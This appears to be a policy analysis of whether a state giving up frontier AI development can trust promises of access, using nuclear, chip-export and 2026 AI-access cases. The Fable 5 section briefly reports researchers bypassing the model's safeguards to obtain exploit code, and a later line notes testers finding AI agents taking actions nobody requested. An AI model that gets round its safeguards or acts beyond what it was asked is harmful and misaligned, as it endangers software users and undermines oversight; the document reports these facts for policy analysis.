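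Hoffman's remedy would also have been unavailable in 1994. In *Budapest Memorandum Myths* (2024), published by Stanford's CISAC, Steven Pifer, who negotiated for the United States, doubts that the Senate would have approved a guarantee. Had Ukraine insisted on one, the talks would have reached an impasse. Hoffman accepts that the Senate remains a severe obstacle and that European governments are now debating whether Article 5 itself is credible. Insisting on a guarantee will therefore often mean no agreement. That could be a good outcome for the example state, which would keep its laboratory, but it is a bad one for anyone trying to limit the number of developers.

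Pifer defends the 1994 bargain, as did Ash Carter, who worked on removing the Soviet weapons as a Pentagon official in the 1990s and later became secretary of defense. Their defense is that Ukraine understood what it was getting, did not control the weapons, and chose correctly.

Pifer reports that American officials told the Ukrainians that the United States would act if Russia broke its promises, but would not send its own forces. Nobody discussed what the action would be. He attributes this to neither side foreseeing Russia's attacks in 2014 and 2022, and thinks Ukraine would otherwise have insisted on more.

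Soldatenko's history makes that hard to believe. The Russian parliament claimed the Crimean port of Sevastopol in 1993, during the talks. Ukraine repeatedly asked for more, and drafted a treaty with binding duties to help it if its borders were violated and to sanction the violator. It signed the weaker text under pressure from Washington and Moscow, with its economy in a perilous state. The negotiators understood the terms and had foreseen the danger, but could not get a stronger text. It is less clear what Ukraine's legislators understood. They had made "security guarantees" in an "international legal document" a condition of joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Ukrainian wording seems to have been chosen to satisfy them.

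The claim about control is about half right. Moscow kept operational control, so Ukraine could not have launched the missiles. But by mid-1993 many of the missile units on Ukrainian soil, including some that guarded the warheads, had sworn loyalty to Ukraine. Budjeryn and Bunn write that Ukraine had the scientific capacity to develop the missing parts of a weapons program fairly quickly, though Pifer doubts that it could have paid for them. Ukraine gave up the option of developing a deterrent and the bargaining power that came with it. This makes Ukraine a closer parallel to the example state than the phrase "third-largest arsenal" suggests.

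At the Harvard conference in 2019, after Russia seized Crimea but before the full-scale invasion, Carter said of Ukraine's decision to give up its nuclear weapons, "I think they made the right choice and history records it that way." Pifer also defended the decision in 2024 and again this month, to Averre (2026), in *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can’t Make Same Mistake with Putin*.

He argues that keeping the weapons would have changed everything else as well. Ukraine would have lost its partnership with NATO, large Western aid programs and cheap loans from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Russia might have attacked in 1994, when Ukraine would have had no Western support, and a first strike could have destroyed most of the weapons. Budjeryn and Bunn think it very possible that Ukraine would not be independent today if it had tried to seize control of them.

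These claims are plausible, but nobody can check them, and Pifer and Carter were defending a policy they had helped carry out. Ukrainian opinion has moved against that policy. About 30% of Ukrainians wanted to keep nuclear weapons in 1994, and 73% wanted them back in a December 2024 poll.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Ukraine could have been right to disarm and still have received too little for it. Pifer disagrees that the United States kept its word merely by not invading. He points to what American officials said in the talks and thinks Washington should have done more. In the roughly three years to late 2024, the United States gave Ukraine well over $100 billion in military and financial aid. The memorandum required none of it, so each new package depended on US politics at the time. In 2019, the US House of Representatives was already investigating allegations that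 President Trump had held back military aid for his own political purposes.

A state considering an offer should therefore ask whether it would be better off without the program even if the promisor later broke its word, and, separately, how much the promise adds. For Ukraine, the answer to the first question may well have been yes, but the written part of the promise added very little.

### Libya and Iran

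Libya agreed in 2003 to give up its nuclear program, which was still far from producing a weapon. In return it got sanctions relief and normal relations with the West. In 2011 an uprising broke out, NATO aircraft attacked government forces, and rebels with Western backing killed Muammar Gaddafi. Governments that distrust disarmament offers often cite the case.

The United States had published no promise to leave Gaddafi in power, so the 2011 intervention in Libya did not really break a written commitment. The case shows that a deal about weapons does not settle other disputes. Eight years after the 2003 deal, different leaders in Washington, London and Paris had to decide whether to intervene in an uprising against Gaddafi, a question the deal had never addressed. Nobody knows whether Libya would have had a working bomb by 2011, or whether NATO would have stayed out if it had. Without the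 uprising, NATO probably would not have intervened.

The example state has the same problem with any assurance that covers only AI, because the United States could keep all its promises about AI and still punish the state over something else.

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is a better test of a written exchange. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium, with inspections, and in return the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union lifted sanctions. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. President Trump still withdrew the United States in May 2018, less than three years after the signing, and restored American sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them step by step.

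The deal contained an unusually strong remedy, known as snapback. Any party that believed Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments could notify the Security Council, and the UN's old sanctions would return thirty days later unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so the vetoes that let Russia and China block most Council action could not protect Iran here.

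Iran had no comparable remedy. When the United States left the nuclear deal, Iran could only complain or stop complying, which the text allowed if sanctions came back. It began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. In August 2025 the United Kingdom, France and Germany cited those excesses and triggered snapback. This automatically restored UN sanctions on Iran that September, even though the United States had left the deal first.

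By then the dispute had gone beyond sanctions. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and a longer war followed in 2026. The war had lasted three and a half months by mid-June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is a U.S.-Iran Deal Within Reach?* (2026), and had closed the Strait of Hormuz and disrupted the world's oil supply.

The two governments then signed a memorandum to end the war and opened 60 days of talks. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reported that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and that the United States would waive its sanctions without permanently ending them. In *2 wars later, US-Iran nuclear diplomacy returns to square one* (Hussain, 2026), analysts described this as the familiar trade of nuclear limits for sanctions relief.

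Trust had suffered. Iran refused to let UN inspectors into the key bombed sites (Al-Monitor, *Iran says won't allow UN inspectors at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026), and new fighting broke out within weeks (Arms Control Association, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, 2026). The UN sanctions had also become an obstacle to peace, because Iran's economic relief depended partly on a deeply divided Security Council and the United States could not deliver all of it alone (Arab News, *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal*, 2026).

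Iran's case shows that a state can keep its side of a verified deal and still lose the benefits when the other side elects a new president. It does not show that keeping a deal leads to war, because Iran and the United States had been enemies for decades, Israel was never a party to the deal, and Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limits by the time of the June 2025 strikes. It is impossible to know whether the strikes would have happened if the United States had stayed in the deal.

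### How often allies honor their commitments in war

Cases like Ukraine, Libya and Iran come to mind because they ended badly. A count of all the promises that states were called on to keep would be a better starting point. No such count seems to exist for security assurances, but political scientists have made several for alliances, which contain guarantees.

Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's study of alliance reliability is one of the few that cover wars after 1945. Storm (2023) describes its method in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a report for Norway's defense research institute. The two researchers began with a list of wars between states from 1816 to 2003, each with at least 500 battle deaths within a year. For each war, they counted one case for every alliance that a state in the war belonged to, provided the war met the conditions in the alliance's treaty. An ally that had promised to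 fight honored its commitment if it fought on its partner's side, which meant sending at least 1,000 troops or losing at least 100. It broke its commitment if it stayed out or joined the enemy.

Allies honored 50% of all commitments and 41% of promises to defend. Storm counts 59 cases before 1945 and 43 from 1945 on, so 41% would be 42 of 102 cases. Storm also gives a rate of 13.95% for defense alliances without naming a period. Six of 43 is 13.95%, so this is almost certainly the rate from 1945 on. The other 36 honored cases would then be among the 59 earlier ones, a rate of 61%.

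A fall from 61% to 14% would be alarming for any state that relies on an ally today, but other studies found higher rates. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states kept about 75% of their alliance commitments, using data that end in 1944. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, found a rate of about two-thirds over two centuries. They also found lower reliability after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but traced the drop in those alliances to a small number of closely related cases. With only 43 cases, a single war that draws in one large alliance can change the average substantially.

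Leeds also found that major powers and non-democracies were more likely to break their commitments. The United States and China are both major powers, and China is not a democracy.

Storm's more basic objection is that the method counts only alliances that failed to prevent a war, so an alliance credible enough to deter every attack never enters the data. Only 19% of the defense alliances active between 1945 and 2003 were tested by a war, compared with 53% in the earlier period. The method also excludes NATO's response to the September 11 attacks, because the attackers were not a state.

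In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, the United States has not honored a single alliance commitment since 1945, but Storm reviewed the cases and found that only five really tested an American promise. Two were crises over Taiwan in the 1950s, and a third was the Bangladesh war of 1971. The other two both come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, both American allies, so helping either would have meant fighting the other. Most American defense treaties also only oblige each side to "act to meet the common danger" under its constitutional processes, which a government can do without sending troops.

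Suppose, using invented numbers, that the example state estimates its risk of attack over ten years at 5% without a guarantee and 2% with one, because a guarantee discourages some attackers. If the guarantor keeps its promise half the time, the guarantee cuts the risk of being attacked and left undefended from 5% to 1%. Three of the four percentage points of reduction come from deterring attacks, which the studies cannot measure, and one comes from the guarantor defending the state.

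So the base rate is a poor measure of a guarantee's value, but a fair warning about what happens once deterrence has failed. A mere assurance should do worse both at deterring an attack and at bringing help after one. It gives an attacker no reason to expect a third country to fight, and if the attacker is the state that made the promise, the victim may have no one else to turn to.

### What carries over to AI

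An American invasion of the example state is very unlikely. Washington is far more likely to cut off or degrade the state's hosted access, or threaten to, in a dispute about something else. Clause 3 of the Budapest Memorandum, on economic coercion, comes closest to covering this, but it would be hard to enforce because a breach depends on the promisor's motive. An official who ordered a service switched off could cite security or a new export rule, and the two governments would end up arguing about intentions. Russia's breach in Crimea was easier to establish because people could see its troops there without knowing Putin's intentions.

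A great power also loses much less by ending a service than by invading. Russia's breach has meant years of war, whereas a president could cut off the example state and restore its access a week later in exchange for a concession. Great powers will therefore probably break access promises more often than promises not to invade, and over smaller things.

The closest precedent for an American offer is the US withdrawal from the Iran deal in 2018. After a change of president, the United States took back sanctions relief, an economic benefit it controlled, while Iran was complying with the deal's limits. Any ten-year promise spans at least two American presidential elections.

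The nuclear cases are less helpful for judging what the renouncing state gives up. Unlike a nuclear arsenal, a laboratory a year behind the frontier cannot deter an invasion, so the example state would lose less protection on the day it signed than a nuclear state would. It would, however, lose the ability to do without American models.

The flaws in these remedies would carry over to an AI agreement almost unchanged. Russia could skip the consultations and veto the Security Council's response, just as the United States or China could block a finding against itself in the two-member council of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. In 2015, diplomats designed a remedy that no great power could veto, the snapback clause, but they aimed it at the renouncing state. Drafters of an AI agreement could use the same mechanism in the example state's favor, so that once the state reported that its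 access had ended, it would be released from the training ban unless a panel voted against the release.

Even that would work only if the example state dared to report the breach, and Kazakhstan's silence about Russia suggests that it might not. A government whose hospitals and ministries run on American models would hesitate to accuse Washington of slowing them down. Years without a complaint would therefore be weak evidence that the United States was keeping its promise.

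## Checking how access promises have held: nuclear fuel and AI

A great power can keep a promise not to invade by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of supply it must act repeatedly. It has to grant each licence, ship each load of fuel or keep a service running, and an official, a legislature or a company can refuse at any step. Hosted access to an AI model also depends on continued supply, so the record of supply promises is a closer guide to it than the record of promises about Ukraine's borders.

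Supply promises also leave better evidence of their reliability than alliances do. War has tested so few alliances since 1945 that studies of their reliability have few cases to count, whereas every shipment tests a thirty-year promise of reactor fuel.

Enriched uranium and frontier AI both come from a few countries, and suppliers of both worry about military use. But a power station can run for a year or more on the fuel already in its core, and its operator can store more, while a hosted model comes with no such reserve.

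### Tarapur: a thirty-year promise and a new law

In 1963 the United States agreed to help build a nuclear power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay, and to supply its fuel until 1993, according to ThePrint's *When President Jimmy Carter lobbied US Congress to allow sales of uranium*. India agreed to run the station on American fuel alone. It also accepted inspections there, which the International Atomic Energy Agency took over in 1971 under its *Agreement between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of India* and the United States.

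In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a Canadian research reactor that used American heavy water, and Tarapur was not involved. But Washington had told India four years earlier that American materials must not be used in explosives, as Senator John Glenn recalled at US Senate hearings in June 1980.

Fuel for Tarapur began to arrive late. India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, in April 1981 that the delays followed a change the United States made to its internal procedures in 1975. In March 1978, President Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which required countries without recognized nuclear weapons to open all their nuclear sites to inspection if they wanted American fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to refuse a licence to any country that had not done so within two years. India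 offered inspections only at Tarapur, which was all the 1963 agreement required.

Carter still tried to keep the supply going. In April 1978 he overruled the commission and sent more than eight tonnes. India asked for 19.8 tonnes that September and a similar amount a year later, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *India pleased with plans by US to sell it uranium* (1980), and Washington delayed both requests while it pressed for wider inspections. On June 19, 1980, Carter approved 39,718 kilograms to cover both. Congress could block the shipment if both houses objected. The House did, but the same motion failed in the Senate, 46 to 48, after Carter telephoned about half a dozen senators.

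American deliveries stopped soon afterwards. In July 1982 Washington proposed that France take over, as Rao told the upper house, the Rajya Sabha, that October. The two governments announced a deal in November. *Not Much beyond “Carterpuri”*, a paper for the American Historical Association, adds that Washington had settled on France by late 1979 and wanted a substitute that would not give Moscow an advantage.

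The senators who opposed the shipments had serious reasons. Glenn called India's test the one documented case of a country making a bomb from materials meant for civil use, and Senator Abraham Ribicoff feared that other states would demand the same exemption. The Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a legal brief from an American nonproliferation group, argues that India broke the agreement first, so the United States was free to suspend deliveries. The United States therefore probably did not simply break its promise. The two governments disagreed about what India had promised in 1963, and the agreement named no outside party to decide.

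India had some leverage. Tarapur's spent fuel held more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, and India maintained that it could do as it liked with the plutonium if fuel deliveries stopped. Henry Rowen of Stanford University told the senators that the plutonium was "a kind of hostage" and that India was practising blackmail. The leverage seems to have worked, at least for a while. Carter told Congress that refusing to supply fuel might let India claim that the United States had broken the agreement, which would free India to reprocess the spent fuel. A State Department official gave another reason, that Washington wanted closer ties with India because of the conflicts in Afghanistan and Iran.

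France did not renew its contract when it ended in 1993, because France too had begun to require inspections at every site. China sent fuel in 1995 and Russia did so later. The United States then reversed its policy. A December 2006 law let the president waive the old requirements for India, and President Bush sent Congress a nuclear cooperation agreement in September 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. India had still not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or given up its weapons, but it regained American cooperation because Washington had come to want it as a partner.

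An AI agreement could require both advance warning and a substitute supplier, as India had at Tarapur. The 1978 law gave India two years' warning, and when the United States could no longer deliver fuel, it found India another supplier, so the station never had to close for lack of American fuel. A substitute would be harder to find for AI, because French uranium was as good as American uranium, while the second-best model may not be as good as the best.

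### Eurodif: owning a share of the plant

In 1975 Iran tried to secure its supply of nuclear fuel by taking a 10% indirect stake in Eurodif, a French-led consortium building a uranium enrichment plant at Tricastin, in the Rhône valley. The Shah's government lent $1 billion for the construction and later added about $180 million. In return, Iran could buy 10% of the plant's output.

The plant opened in 1979, the year of the Iranian revolution. The new government cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear program, including its orders from Eurodif, and stopped paying. A few years later it changed its mind and asked for uranium, but France, which by then was selling arms to Iraq for its war against Iran, refused. France held that Iran had abandoned its contract, which ran out in 1990.

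Iran demanded its loan back. Eurodif claimed compensation for the cancelled orders, took the dispute to arbitration and asked French courts to freeze the loan as security. France and Iran settled in 1991, and France repaid about $1.6 billion in all. Iran kept its stake in Eurodif but got no enriched uranium from its plant, which closed in 2012.

Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that Iran must enrich uranium at home. Their argument is weakened by the fact that Iran cancelled first and had no finished power reactor that needed the fuel. But Iran's stake in the plant did not help when relations worsened, because the plant was in France and nothing could leave it without French permission.

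The same problem would arise if a promisor offered the example state shares in an AI company or part ownership of an American data center. The shares would pay dividends and might entitle the state to compensation in a dispute, but they would not oblige the US government to allow the AI service to be exported. Iran did recover its money, but only twelve years after the revolution.

### A fuel bank that no supplier controls

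The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium for states that lose their supplier. Its board approved the idea in December 2010, and in 2019 the agency filled a store in Oskemen, eastern Kazakhstan, with 90 tonnes, enough to load one large reactor. Donors gave $150 million. The largest share, $50 million, came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit backed by the investor Warren Buffett. The rest came from the United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan.

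A state can buy from the bank if it meets three conditions:

1. Its supply has broken down in exceptional circumstances, and it cannot get fuel on the market, from another government or in any other way.
2. The agency has concluded that the state has not diverted declared nuclear material, and no question about its inspections is before the agency's board.
3. It has an agreement in force that puts all its nuclear material under inspection.

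The state pays the market price in advance and does not have to promise never to enrich uranium itself. The board set these conditions beforehand, and the agency's director general applies them to each request, so a supplier that has cut a state off cannot veto the release.

The bank holds 90 tonnes of a uranium compound that is about two-thirds uranium by weight, which would have covered roughly three years of Tarapur's orders at 19.8 tonnes a year. But India would have failed the third condition because it kept some of its reactors closed to inspectors, which was also why it lost American fuel. The bank protects a state whose supplier cuts it off over trade, an unrelated quarrel or a change of government, but not one that both its supplier and the inspectors distrust.

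The bank's location is another weak point because Kazakhstan has no ocean port, and the agency had to negotiate transit with Russia and China to move fuel in and out. No state is known to have drawn on the bank, but it is hard to tell whether the reserve discourages cut-offs or the uranium market has simply had enough sellers. It is even less clear whether anyone could keep a similar reserve of AI, since stored uranium stays useful for decades and a model falls behind within months.

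### Chips: three tiers, then case by case

American controls on AI began with hardware. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and France, could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Each of the other countries, well over a hundred, had a cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to 2027. A government could double its cap by agreeing to align its technology policy with Washington's.

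The rule was meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest training clusters in places the United States trusted. Smuggling was a real problem, but the middle group included NATO members such as Poland and Portugal, along with Switzerland, Israel, India and Singapore, and some of these governments complained loudly. They could lobby or negotiate, but the rule gave them no way to appeal their placement.

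The example state would probably have been in the middle group. Its 27,500 Rubin chips would have exceeded the cap if each counted as more than about 1.8 H100s, and a Rubin chip is much faster than that. The state would have learned this after planning its cluster, 120 days before most of the rule took effect.

The caps never took effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation," as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. The administration also dropped the control on exports of model weights that the rule would have created.

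This was good news for the countries in the middle, but it made planning difficult. A government that had spent the spring redesigning its data centers to fit under the cap, or making concessions to get it raised, had wasted the effort. By December 2025, eleven months after Washington set limits on sales to Poland, President Trump was saying that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, the main rival of the United States.

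The administration replaced the tiers with separate deals, such as those with the Gulf states. Washington had required licences for advanced chip exports to these states since late 2023, again because it feared that the technology would leak to China. In May 2025 Trump visited the region and announced a partnership with the United Arab Emirates that, according to press reports, could bring the country up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Washington issued the first licences for American companies operating there months later. In November the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each for G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, with security and reporting requirements.

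For G42 that was 7% of the reported annual figure, six months after the announcement. Some of the gap is to be expected, because data centers take time to build and the 500,000 was never a commitment. But press reports also tied the delay to the Emirates' promised investments in the United States, which had nothing to do with chip security. A drafter who sees a large number in an access promise should check which office issues the licences and what else it may ask for before issuing them.

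Delivered chips are much safer than chips on order. Washington did not try to take back hardware it had already released in either episode.

### June 2026: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order that most frightened foreign governments came on Friday, June 12, 2026, and concerned Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for cyber defense.

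Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the words "until further notice." The order covered the company's own foreign employees. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect at once, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

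Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept running. Customers abroad had no warning, but the company had a little. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble before the letter. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

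#### The reasons

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously to the concern, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that officials feared military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse such models. The CIA director compared the most advanced ones to nuclear weapons. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a worry about one group linked to China, but cites only anonymous sources.

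The fear was reasonable in principle. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. If someone had completely bypassed those safeguards, they would have had a very dangerous tool.

It is unclear whether the Amazon report showed anything of the kind. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake in that conclusion, and the letter contained no details of the concern, so outsiders could not properly check either side. Rasser thinks this was the real failure, because the government had no trusted process for testing the claim and no remedy between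 doing nothing and a worldwide ban.

The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on military uses of its models. Rasser thinks an objective observer could suspect personal animosity, though his argument doesn't depend on it. But OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that month at the government's request, which suggests officials were worried about more than one company.

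#### The return

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 approved American companies and agencies. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and on July 1 Fable 5 was available worldwide again. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Foreign partners in the Mythos program were still waiting for access after the American organizations had regained it.

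An approved licence could have restored a foreign customer's access, but Anthropic would have had to apply for it. Legion LegalTech, a customer, brought the first legal challenge on June 23, arguing that the order had no basis in law. Lawyers still disagree about whether it did. Foreign governments had no formal recourse. European leaders met Trump and Amodei at that month's G7 summit, but RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that they did not discuss the directive and that the meeting was inconclusive. Nine days before the order, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) had warned middle powers that siding with the United States or China "does not guarantee access to the most cutting-edge models in a crisis."

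#### What it would have meant for the example state

Suppose the example state had already held the strongest form of the access promise, which guarantees the best American models on the same day and at the same price as American customers. The United States would have kept that promise in the case of Fable 5, because Americans lost the model too. But the order was aimed only at foreigners, and American customers lost access only because the company could not tell which customers were foreign.

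The accident probably helped foreign users, since the shutdown angered American businesses with influence in Washington. If companies start checking nationality, a future order could cut off the example state without affecting any American customer, and Washington would face much less pressure to reverse it. A promise of equal treatment would then be more useful in one way, because a breach would be obvious, but Washington would also have less to lose by breaking it.

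Commentators have also attributed the quick reversal to fears that foreign rivals would gain ground while a leading American model was frozen, although The Next Web points out that no official has said so. A state that had agreed to buy only American AI would have weakened that pressure too.

The June 2026 shutdown gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. One event in one year is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from one shutdown every forty years to more than five a year. However, the episode shows how fast a cut-off can happen, and that it can affect allies and rivals alike.

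### Britain's early access

Leading laboratories have voluntarily let Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, test their models before release. The institute tested Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving it to the institute, the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

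The explanation came out on September 24. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the story. A senior American official said the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first, and that this was its policy with every new frontier model "because they're American companies."

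Excluding Britain made some sense. A model that finds security holes gives a head start to whoever has it first, and a government can fairly want to patch its own networks before others, even friends, see the tool. Since June, a voluntary arrangement under the executive order on AI has also given the US government up to 30 days with the most capable models before other trusted partners get them, and Britain's exclusion extended that idea. But the British testers were unlikely attackers, and they have found real problems, including AI agents that took actions nobody had asked for.

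On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that the institute would keep its access. Narayan had lobbied for this and gave some of the credit to a summit hosted by King Charles. When Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

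Access seems to have continued. On December 1 the AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which reports tests of OpenAI's newest flagship with its cyber safeguards switched off. A laboratory would be very unlikely to allow that for a government whose access it wanted to limit, though the tests may have taken place after the release.

The harm was small, the reversal took a few weeks, and ordinary British users could still use whatever was on public sale. But Britain is one of the United States' closest allies, and its institute is the best-funded public body that regularly tests frontier models, which also benefits the American companies. The example state has no such institute, and its ministers might wait a long time to hear from the White House.

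Other European allies were also waiting on Washington's decisions. Before the NATO summit in July, their governments were pressing for access to Mythos-class models for their own cyber defense. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, describes American policy as swinging between export controls and wider access for allies.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Warning | Stated reason | Who was hit | How it ended | Recourse |
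|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarapur fuel, 1975–82 | Two years under the 1978 law, after earlier delays | Nuclear test; India refused inspections at all its sites | One Indian power station | France took over in 1982 | No outside judge; India held the spent fuel |
| Eurodif, 1979–91 | None known | Iran had abandoned its contract | Iran | France repaid the loan; no uranium | Arbitration and French courts |
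| US chip tiers, 2025 | 120 days | Chips leaking to China | Over a hundred countries | Dropped after four months, before the caps applied | Lobbying, or a deal for a higher cap |
| Gulf chip licences, 2023–25 | About a month in 2023 | Chips leaking to China | Gulf governments and companies | Partial approvals in late 2025 | Negotiation |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | None for customers | Bypass of cyber safeguards | Every user of both models | Lifted after 18 days, with conditions | Licence applications; a customer's lawsuit |
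| British testing, September 2026 | None known | Securing US systems first | One government institute | Reversed within weeks | Lobbying by a minister |

It would be unfair to read the table as a list of broken promises, because none of these cases involved breaking a bargain in which a state had renounced AI. India had refused to renounce nuclear weapons. Iran had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Eurodif contract was a separate commercial deal. Neither the chip rules nor the British testers' access rested on a treaty. A signed agreement with a named service and a fixed term would bind Washington more tightly than any of the AI arrangements here, and American officials might hesitate to break it.

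The table can also be read less reassuringly. In most rows the recipient could fall back on an older model, a second supplier or a program of its own, and a renouncing state would have less. The stated reasons were also mostly about security, and a state promising access will always want a security exception in any agreement it signs. Unless that exception is limited, every American episode since 2023 could happen again without a breach.

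### What China has offered

China's main offer is its companies' openly released models. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them. Singapore has built its national AI program on Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America, according to RUSI. These models have narrowed the gap with American ones. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro do about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

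The World AI Cooperation Organization is the diplomatic side of China's offer. When Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, he said that China was willing to share its experience and products with other countries, particularly in the Global South, but he named no model, quantity or date. This is an expression of goodwill, and the example state would need a separate contract or treaty before it could count on receiving anything.

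Beijing is not publicly known to have ordered a company to withdraw an AI model from foreign users. Most interruptions in access have come from the receiving countries, as when Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025. On this narrow measure, China's record is better than that of the United States.

It is also a much easier record to keep, since Beijing cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. But Chinese companies have never promised to publish their best work, and Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. A cut-off of hosted Chinese models that foreign ministries depended on would be a better comparison with the June order, but few governments have depended on them so far.

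China has used other supplies for leverage. In 2010, during a dispute over a fishing boat, shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for weeks, though Beijing denied ordering an embargo. Rare earths are metals used in motors, magnets and electronics, and China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025 it responded to American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of them, and the delays held up carmakers in Europe and Japan, which were not part of the dispute. It announced much wider controls that October and suspended them within weeks, after Trump and President Xi Jinping reached a truce. This pattern of sudden controls, harm to third countries and partial reversal looks a lot like the American record on chips.

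So a Chinese promise of continued access deserves about as much caution as an American one. But a ministry running a downloaded Chinese model on its own machines would have seen no change on June 12.

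## Working out whether the promise will still pay its maker

Past cases show how promises have failed, but a government weighing a new offer also has to judge whether the promisor will still want to keep its promise four or eight years later. Sincerity at signing is only a small part of that judgment, because closing the laboratory may remove the promisor's reasons for making the promise.

### How a deal can undermine itself

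James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight. War costs both sides something, so there should always be a settlement that leaves both better off. He answered that states hide their strength and resolve, and that they may be unable to trust each other to keep a settlement even when neither is hiding anything.

Fearon imagines two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff in town, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Fearon assumes that both sides understand each other's motives perfectly and that those motives never change. They distrust each other only because one of them will have a reason to break the deal.

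A promise between states usually stops serving its maker's interests because their relative power has changed. Suppose one state is about to become much stronger than its neighbor. It would gladly promise not to exploit its strength, because the promise might prevent an attack now. But next year it will be able to demand more, and the neighbor will have to give in. Even if the rising state concedes everything this year, that may not make up for what the neighbor loses in all the later years. The neighbor may therefore do better by attacking while it still can, without expecting an invasion, to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later.

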